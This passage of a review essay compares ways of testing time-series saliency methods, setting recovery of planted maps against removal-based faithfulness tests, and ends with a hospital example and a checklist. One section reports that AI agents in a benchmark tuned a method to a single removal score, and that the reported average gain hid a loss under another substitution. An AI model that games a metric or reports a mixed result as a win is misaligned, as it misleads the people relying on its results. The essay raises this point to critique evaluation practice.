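In both studies by Baer's group, the steps the network used remain unknown. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) removed this uncertainty in *AttributionLab* by setting the network's weights by hand. They worked with images rather than time series, but their approach extends the white-box test from a short formula to a full neural network.

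In the first example, a network ignores planted features. It was trained on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and one near the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy. It still classified both images correctly when only the edge objects remained, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when only the central objects did. Training on two images is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

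In the main experiment, each image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the colour with the most pixels. One part of the network detects each colour exactly, another counts the pixels, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, pixels of the other three lower it, and the background has no effect. The true map therefore has both positive and negative values, and all pixels of the same colour are equally important.

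Zhang and colleagues measured precision and recall with the attribution scores as weights, combined them into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), and counted 0.5 or more as a pass:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values | Passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the image is divided into regions |
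| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background as the baseline, fail with black |
| GradCAM and IBA, which use the network's internal activations | Pass on positive pixels |
| ExPerturb, a learned mask for images | Passes on positive pixels, with high recall and low precision |

The black baseline failed even though the true background, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel, looks almost black. The network had a built-in reaction to any colour outside its intended data, including black. ExPerturb is the method here most similar to Dynamask and its successors. Its mask also covered pixels that did not support the prediction, so a learned mask can include irrelevant inputs even when we know exactly what the network uses.

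Zhang and colleagues also used that built-in reaction to evaluate the removal tests. Extra channels in the network respond to unfamiliar colours and feed random signals into the pixel counter, which imitates how unpredictably a trained network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers ranked eight methods by F1 and by three removal tests that used black for missing pixels. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first, and insertion adds pixels to a blank image. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the sum of their scores.

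The group report higher rank correlations with the truth when the network has no such reaction. But the rankings they print give different correlations from the ones they report:

| Test | Reported, with reaction | Reported, without | From printed rankings, with | From printed rankings, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
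| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both versions point the same way but, more seriously, the comparison changes the ground truth along with the reaction. The rankings with the reaction use a truth that includes only positive pixels, and those without it use all relevant pixels. Deletion, the test most like CPD, puts the eight methods in the same order in both cases, so all of its improvement comes from the change in the F1 ranking. According to an appendix, the second network is also still susceptible to unfamiliar colours. The mechanism is plausible, and the black baseline shows that it can ruin a map, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much it distorts a ranking of methods.

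A simpler task gives much better agreement. A hand-written network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Zhang and colleagues removed pixels one at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed, a method similar to CPD. The rank correlation between this deletion score and F1 was 0.98. But the output changes exactly when a white pixel is removed, so the score practically counts planted pixels. The result shows that recovery and stepwise removal agree when the planted map is exactly right, all marked inputs have equal effects and the substitute value has no effect of its own.

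### Changing the architecture

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) kept the data and methods fixed and changed the network. They combined ten designs with seven kinds of background signal to make 70 datasets. Each series has 50 steps and 50 features, and most designs add 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtract 1 in the other. The block is large or small, and fixed or moving. The networks were two versions of the LSTM (a recurrent network similar to the GRU), a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a Transformer. The main results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%.

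The architecture affected precision and recall more than anything else, and the saliency methods did not differ clearly. On the LSTM, removing the highest-scored cells was hardly more damaging than removing cells in a random order. On the TCN, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, caused the steepest drops in accuracy on every dataset. Many maps highlighted the right time steps but marked nearly every feature within them.

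To check whether this came from the data, the group also gave the series to an ordinary image network, with time as one axis of the picture. Its maps separated the planted cells from their neighbours much better than the TCN's did. The TCN's maps also became readable when the group turned images of handwritten digits into series with a single feature, but not when the series had two or 28 features. Recovery on a synthetic dataset therefore depends partly on the network.

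Ismail and colleagues handled removal with more care than most. They replaced cells with fresh values from the background distribution, which they knew, so the altered series stayed closer to the training data than they would with zeros. They still found that a steep drop in accuracy did not indicate good recovery, and that the methods with the steepest drops usually had the lowest precision and recall. Their figures for the TCN show a mild case. Lower is better for accuracy area, the area under the accuracy curve as cells disappear:

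| Method | Fixed block: AUP, AUR | Fixed block: accuracy area | Moving block: AUP, AUR | Moving block: accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.328, 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229, 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300, 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247, 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344, 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288, 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Gradients with TSR | 0.381, 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326, 0.456 | 84.00 |

(These AUPs and AURs weight cells by their scores and average over levels of removal, so they aren't comparable with those on Switch-Feature.)

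On the fixed block, the three standard methods rank in opposite orders on AUP and accuracy. The group also tested its own addition, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which first scores each time step by how much the map changes when that step is hidden, then does the same for features, and multiplies the two scores. Gradients with TSR rank first on every measure in the table, so improving recovery did not worsen results on the removal test here.

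The low recovery scores are probably not due to the methods alone. The large blocks mark more than 35% of the 2,500 cells, or over 875. With standard normal noise, the average of three planted cells would separate the classes with about 96% accuracy, enough to pass the group's threshold, and the average of ten would give 99.9%. A network could therefore ignore almost the entire planted map and still pass. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative cells, but they still compute precision and recall against the full block.

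Reviewers objected that synthetic results may not translate into conclusions about real datasets. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, saw merit in this criticism and found the reliance on image-like series limiting, but liked the idea of using the datasets as a kind of "unit test". That seems sensible, because a method that fails on an easy block deserves suspicion. However, small differences between methods that pass are a poor guide to how they would rank on hospital records.

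### Separating sufficiency from necessity

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, changed what the explanation has to do. They argue that masks such as Dynamask and Extrmask look for cells that are sufficient to preserve a prediction without checking whether they are necessary for it. Let $\hat y$ be the original prediction, $\hat y_{\text{keep}}$ the prediction when only the marked cells keep their values, and $\hat y_{\text{remove}}$ the prediction when only the marked cells lose them. Ma and colleagues define the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity as

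$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y \mid \hat y_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat y), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(\hat y_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat y \mid \hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y).$$

In the earlier alarm example, a mask that marks only one of the two high readings is sufficient but has a necessity of zero.

The TimePNS method starts with a mask that preserves the prediction. It also learns a small set of hidden factors that could have generated the series, changes one factor at a time, and lets the change spread to later steps. If the model's confidence in its prediction falls, the factor counts as necessary, and a second round of training shifts the mask towards such factors.

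The group tested it with a Transformer on three datasets with planted patterns. CORTX, one of the competitors, trains a fast explainer by contrastive learning, and SGT takes gradients from a network trained to give cleaner maps. Each entry gives AUPRC, AUP and AUR:

| Method | SeqComb | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.31, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.50 |
| WinIT | 0.28, 0.76, 0.21 | 0.17, 0.11, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.55, 0.46 |
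| CORTX | 0.36, 0.56, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.70, 0.49, 0.33 |
| SGT | 0.49, 0.50, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.21, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.41, 0.39 |
| TimeX | 0.69, 0.83, 0.39 | 0.87, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.72, 0.64 |
| TimeX++ | 0.67, 0.88, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.74, 0.64 |
| TimePNS | 0.75, 0.92, 0.32 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.76, 0.64 |

TimePNS ranks the planted cells best by AUPRC on all three datasets, but it never has the best AUR. On SeqComb, four competitors have a higher AUR.

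The group tested faithfulness on three real datasets covering epilepsy, finger movements and spoken words. They kept or removed the highest-scored cells and measured how well the classifier still worked. TimePNS ranked first on both tests on every dataset, and removing the cells it scored highest also changed the predicted probabilities most.

So the method that scores best on faithfulness also scores best on recovery by AUPRC, but not by AUR. The results can't show whether the other methods rank in the same order on both, because Ma and colleagues measured recovery only on synthetic data and faithfulness only on real data. They also isolated the effect of the second round of training only on real data, where it improved both sufficiency and necessity, so it is still unknown whether looking for necessary cells improves recovery.

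The keep test can miss large differences between methods, as it did on one epilepsy series. Ma and colleagues kept the half of the cells ranked highest by TimeX, TimeX++ or TimePNS, and all three selections preserved the prediction well. Removing the same cells lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. Either the cells TimeX selected or the rest of the series was enough for the prediction. Ma and colleagues chose this series as an illustration, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

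Their most useful comparison is limited to cells on which two maps disagree. They took the top 25% of cells from TimePNS and from TimeX or TimeX++, set aside the cells common to both maps, and replaced each map's remaining cells with random values. Replacing the cells unique to TimePNS usually changed the output more, and for confident predictions it did so in five of six comparisons.

### Applying these designs to Switch-Feature

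A hand-written recurrent network would give the clearest evidence about Switch-Feature. It would update the probability of each hidden state from row to row and weight the three versions of the label rule by those probabilities. If ContraLSP still had a lower CPD than Integrated Gradients on that network, training could not be the cause, but ties, the mask's objective and the choice of substitute would remain possible explanations. The existing AttributionLab results cannot be used to test for ties, because marked pixels of the same colour have equal effects and a binary mask loses nothing, whereas the planted readings in Switch-Feature have unequal effects.

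Repeating the Switch-Feature experiment with an LSTM, a TCN and a Transformer, as Ismail and colleagues did on their data, would show whether the gap occurs only with the GRU. Jang and colleagues' results on MIMIC-III suggest that it doesn't, since both masks also had lower CPDs than Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network, although that dataset has no planted map. Changing the architecture also changes which cells the model uses, so a different result could be due to either the masks or the network.

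The class effect that Baer's group found is probably a smaller problem on Switch-Feature, at least when zeros replace the removed values. In an average row from the second state, (0, −1, 0), removing the planted reading leaves three zeros, so every version of the label rule gives 0.5 and the ideal model from the previous section changes its prediction by 0.23. In an average row from the first state, the prediction changes by between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the contents of the model's memory. The trained GRU may behave differently, and calculating CPD separately for steps with high and low predictions would show whether it does. Even a strong class effect would not explain the gap by itself, because all the methods are tested on the same network with the same substitute.

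One could run the comparison of disagreeing cells directly on the maps that Jang and colleagues scored. For each series, one would take the 30 highest-ranked cells from ContraLSP and from Integrated Gradients, set aside the cells that appear in both sets, and remove the rest of each set from the series in turn. It would also help to count how many of the removed cells the planted map marks. If nearly all of them are planted in both sets, ContraLSP loses on CPD because of how it ranks the planted cells. If the more influential cells from Integrated Gradients are often unplanted, the network depends on readings that the label rule doesn't use, and the planted map is the wrong standard for judging explanations of the network.

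## What the divergence means for choosing an explanation method

Researchers disagree about which test should count when recovery and faithfulness conflict. Some value comparing explanations with the planted map because it doesn't require altering the inputs, while others care only about how the trained model behaves. Still others think neither test is enough, because a saliency map scores each cell separately and misses how readings depend on one another.

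### Planted truth needs no substitutions

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, point out that removal tests on real data depend on judgement calls, such as what to put in place of a missing reading. With synthetic data that has a planted answer, a tester can score a saliency map without changing any input. The researchers use planted data to supplement their removal tests.

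Their own model, IB-Forecast, selects a small share of the input and computes its forecast from that share and each feature's average level, scale and usual daily cycle. The selection also serves as the explanation. For the planted test, they generate series with four features and 96 steps, from which the model predicts the next 24. Some features contain a six-step pulse that affects their future, and the planted map marks only the pulse. A harder version adds a decoy, a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same feature. The decoy helps predict the future, but the planted map doesn't mark it.

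The decoy results are the strongest objection to relying on planted truth. PatchDecomp, a competing forecaster that adds up contributions from short stretches of the input, had an AUROC of 0.900 without the decoy and 0.815 with it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to PatchDecomp using the decoy. If they are right, its map scored lower because it correctly marked an input the model used.

The same thing happened to IB-Forecast. When they weakened the penalty on how much information it takes from the input, it began to select the decoy, and its AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.88 to between 0.09 and 0.36. The map was now worse than random by the planted standard, even though it still marked the readings that went into the forecast. (Unselected readings can have an indirect effect, because the model reads the whole series when it decides what to select.)

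Planted maps involve judgement calls too. In another version of the data, the future depends on how far a 24-step ramp rises, and the map marks the whole ramp. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't need the whole ramp, so every method loses recall.

### Only the model's behaviour counts

Jang and colleagues call real datasets "more crucial for practical applications" than synthetic ones, and they judge a saliency map by how the model's output changes when inputs are removed. On this view, the label rule matters only if the model learned it. That seems right as a definition of what an explanation should describe, but it is hard to measure because removal tests measure the model's output only on altered series.

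Removal scores also depend on how concentrated the model's evidence is. Zheng and colleagues measure how much the forecast changes when the selected readings are removed, then subtract how much it changes when only those readings remain. A score near 1 is good. They compare IB-Forecast with DLinear, a linear forecaster whose weights give the exact contribution of every reading. This exact explanation scored only 0.387 on ETTh1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings, while IB-Forecast's explanation of its own forecasts scored 0.950. DLinear spreads its evidence over the whole series, so no small selection of readings can reproduce its forecast.

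This is a smaller problem when every map explains the same network, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments. But when the maps explain different models, a lower removal score doesn't show that an explanation is worse. The score also depends on how much of the input is selected. Without a limit, IB-Forecast selected its entire input and scored a perfect 1.000, which Zheng and colleagues rightly call vacuous.

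### Scores for single cells miss temporal structure

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls output-change tests "necessary but insufficient" and argues that explanations should target what the model learned, not what generated the data. The paper is about forecasting models, and it argues that an explanation should identify which inputs affect the forecast directly and which matter only through other inputs.

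It sets two conditions. Two models that agree on all realistic data must receive the same explanation, and an input must score zero if it tells us nothing more about the output once all the other inputs are known. The paper tests these on series of just two readings. In one case the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$, and there are two models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

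The bracket is zero on all realistic data, so the models always agree there. Integrated Gradients still gives $x_1$ a score of 0 for $f_1$ and 0.20 for $f_3$, because the gradient also measures what would happen if the relation between the readings broke. FIT and WinIT correctly give $x_1$ zero for both models, but they also give it zero in another test where it has a real effect of its own. Dynamask is right in all three tests, although its score for the real effect is only 0.01.

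The paper proposes replacing the usual saliency map with a larger table that records the influence of each feature, at each time, on each forecast feature. It gives inconsistent reasons for needing this table. In the abstract, the problem is how existing methods calculate their scores, but in a later section it is the use of a single number per cell. Dynamask's results support the first reason, since it passes with one number per cell.

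A deeper objection is that the second condition can leave no reading with a nonzero score. If $x_2$ is an exact multiple of $x_1$, each reading determines the other, so neither adds anything once the other is known. Both must then score zero, even though the output of $f_1$ is $\beta x_2$. Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but neighbouring readings on a smooth curve are nearly duplicates. According to the paper itself, no existing method meets its standard in general.

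All three positions allow a white-box test, where the tester knows what the function depends on, and the paper recommends using models with known coefficients for this. The disagreement is mostly about what to do with a trained network, and that choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

### What papers call faithfulness

Readers can't tell from the word "faithfulness" which test a paper used. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that divides a series into patches and adds up their contributions. They rightly warn in the introduction that a faithful explanation may show a model's reliance on background noise, but in the appendix they count agreement with planted masks as faithfulness.

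The synthetic series used by Xie and colleagues contain 16-step patterns that define the class. Two of the four datasets also shift the last feature slightly by an amount that depends on the class, but the mask doesn't mark this shift. Plain gradients scored below random on both (an AUPRC of 0.148 against 0.199, and 0.317 against 0.389). They comfortably beat random on the other two datasets, where the unmarked distractors are unrelated to the class. The network may have been using the shift, which is a real clue to the class. If so, the gradient maps lost points on a test of faithfulness for correctly showing what the network used. Xie and colleagues don't check whether this happened.

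In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) distinguish recovering the planted map from explaining the model faithfully, and they are more careful about their planted data. Their method groups features that vary together, splits each group's series where its behaviour changes, and calculates one Shapley value for each resulting block. The planted patterns in their synthetic data are blocks of the same kind, and they warn that this design "may favor GS-SHAP". The method's maps had an average overlap with the planted cells of 0.403 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.324 for the next best method and less than 0.09 for the other four.

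Removing the cells their method ranked highest also caused the largest increase in prediction error on four real datasets, a result that can't be due to the planted blocks. Still, the recovery result mainly shows that a method does well when its assumptions match the data. The smoothing in ContraLSP raises the same concern on Switch-Feature.

### The risk of optimising one score

In Garikaparthi and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents tried to raise CPD on PAM. The benchmark also lists AUP and AUR among its metrics, but PAM has no planted saliency map, so the main result doesn't show how well a method recovers one.

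Garikaparthi and colleagues report that GPT-5's best run beat TIMING when averages were substituted but not when zeros were. They also report that the run improved by 11.5% on ordinary Integrated Gradients, the best method the agent was given. That figure is the mean of a 31% gain with averages and an 8% loss with zeros, so it makes a mixed result look like a win and hides the disagreement between substitutions, which was the most informative part.

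The other two runs scored much lower, so the mean CPD over all three was 0.329 with averages and 0.337 with zeros, well below Integrated Gradients on both. Of 15 runs across five research tasks, the best run here was the only one to beat the supplied methods. That success rate is for GPT-5, and newer models may fit a method to CPD much more easily.

People can do the same thing without an agent. Jang and colleagues warn that simply setting the negative scores of Integrated Gradients to zero can produce state-of-the-art results on the older removal measures. Liu and colleagues chose ContraLSP's settings by AUP and AUR, which carries the same risk. A simple protection is to report results on a test that was not used to choose the settings.

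### Three questions about one hospital model

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die. A clinician, an engineer and a scientist would each need something different from an explanation of it.

A clinician wants to know which readings moved a patient's risk score. How well a method recovers the planted saliency map is irrelevant here, because the question is about the model's score and not the rule that governs real deaths. The clinician also needs to know whether each reading raised or lowered the score, relative to a sensible baseline. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.60 for this patient and 0.20 for a typical stable patient. With the stable patient's record as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores must add up to 0.40, perhaps +0.30 for lactate, +0.15 for breathing rate and −0.05 for blood pressure. Yesterday's record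 would be the better baseline for explaining why the risk has risen since then, but comparing the patient with an all-zero record would be of no use to a clinician.

The evidence favours gradient methods for this purpose, mainly because of their high CPD on MIMIC-III and other real datasets. TIMING sometimes scores much higher than Integrated Gradients. On the boiler data, its CPD with zero substitution was 1.578 against 0.752 for Integrated Gradients, but on the freezer data it was 0.409 against 0.405. TIMING also needs settings that suit the length of the series. In Zheng and colleagues' removal test on ETTh1, it scored 0.404 with default settings and 0.660 after tuning, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.567. Since TIMING's scores don't add up to the change in risk, plain Integrated Gradients seems the better first choice for the clinician.

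The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Xie and colleagues compared the accuracy lost when the most important parts of a series are removed first with the accuracy lost when the least important are removed first. FIT did better than Integrated Gradients on all seven of their real datasets. Their test removes many readings together, so opposing effects may cancel, but the result is a reason to check the ranking on the hospital's own model.

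A clinician might instead want a short list of readings that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Learned masks are designed to find such a list, but they did poorly in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. On three real datasets, keeping only the top readings from Dynamask or Extrmask changed the forecast more than keeping those from Integrated Gradients, even though the masks were optimised for 500 steps per batch. Zheng and colleagues had to adapt both masks from classification to forecasting, which may have made them perform worse.

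Medical plausibility is a weak check in either case. Jang and colleagues note that TIMING's maps for surviving patients highlight low blood pressure, which they link to stability. In intensive care, low blood pressure can also indicate shock, so a doctor could find a medical reason for either a positive or a negative attribution.

The engineer wants to know whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't. Suppose the records show a missing lactate test as zero. Doctors order the test more often for patients who look ill, so the model could learn to treat a zero as a sign of lower risk. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a removal test that substitutes zeros would both miss this. The engineer should use a typical measured value as the baseline and also replace the lactate column with columns from other patients. This replacement also works for features that stay constant over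 time, such as age.

An audit should favour methods that rarely miss a real effect, even if they raise some false alarms. FIT and WinIT are less suitable because they missed an effect in the two-reading test. Masks that only preserve the prediction are also less suitable because they can omit a spurious input that duplicates a legitimate one. Gradient methods and the occlusion of whole features are better choices. The engineer may even want the sensitivity that *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* treats as an error, because $f_1$ and $f_3$ will stop giving the same output if one of two sensors that normally agree develops a fault.

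Before trusting any method, the engineer can plant a shortcut in a copy of the data, retrain the network, and confirm that its predictions change when the shortcut moves. A suitable method should then mark the shortcut. The planted data can test faithfulness here because the engineer has checked that the model uses the shortcut.

The scientist wants to know what drives survival and cares about the model only as a tool. Recovery is the relevant test here, preferably on simulated records that resemble the real ones. ContraLSP and Extrmask have the best recovery on Switch-Feature, but that advantage doesn't carry over to every kind of planted data. These are the results for several methods on Zheng and colleagues' pulses, all explaining the same network:

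| Method | AUROC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of short stretches | 0.891 | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Extrmask | 0.868 | 0.294 | 0.343 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.611 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.310 | 0.366 |
| Random map | 0.492 | 0.031 | 0.492 |

Simple occlusion beat Extrmask and Dynamask on all three scores, even though both were given the true share of marked cells in advance. A scientist should therefore choose a method by comparing candidates on simulations with several kinds of planted pattern, including some that don't suit the favoured method.

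On the real records, the scientist can retrain a network on only the highest-ranked time steps and see how well it predicts the outcome. They also need to retrain one on randomly chosen steps for comparison. When Xie and colleagues kept 20% of the time steps in a dataset of handwritten characters, accuracy was 0.938 with AnchorMoE's choice of steps, 0.939 with FIT's and 0.771 with a random choice, so much of the information was available almost anywhere in the series.

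Even a map with perfect recovery on simulated data can't show that a reading causes the outcome in real patients. For example, high lactate may predict death because it reflects poor circulation, and lowering it directly might not help patients. The map can suggest what to study next, but establishing causation requires an experiment or another study designed to test for it.

### A short checking procedure

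Anyone comparing methods on synthetic data can avoid most of these problems with five checks:

1. **Confirm that the network learned the label rule.** Compare its outputs with the best possible predictions, especially where the rule and a likely shortcut disagree.

2. **Include a white-box test.** A linear model with known weights is an easy start. Give the inputs unequal effects and make some of them correlated, so that the test can reveal a method that finds the right cells but ranks them badly.

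3. **Report a ranking score beside AUR.** In the table above, the random map has more than twice the AUR of Integrated Gradients, while AUROC puts Integrated Gradients far ahead. Including a random map makes this kind of failure easy to see.

4. **State how the code handles ties, signs and substitutions.** For a nearly binary mask, report how many cells tie at the cutoff and average the removal score over several random orders of those cells. Say whether the code takes absolute values before it rescales the map, and give the exact value that replaces each removed cell.

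5. **Run several removal tests.** Use at least two substitutions and several cutoffs, including the number of planted cells. Remove cells both together and one at a time, include a random order, and report each class separately, since Baer and colleagues found large differences between classes. Run every method under every substitution. Kim and Park found that their method's removal score on electricity transformer data fell by only 4% to 5% when zeros or noise took the place of averages, but they didn't repeat this for its competitors, so the ranking could still change. If it does, report both rankings instead of averaging them.
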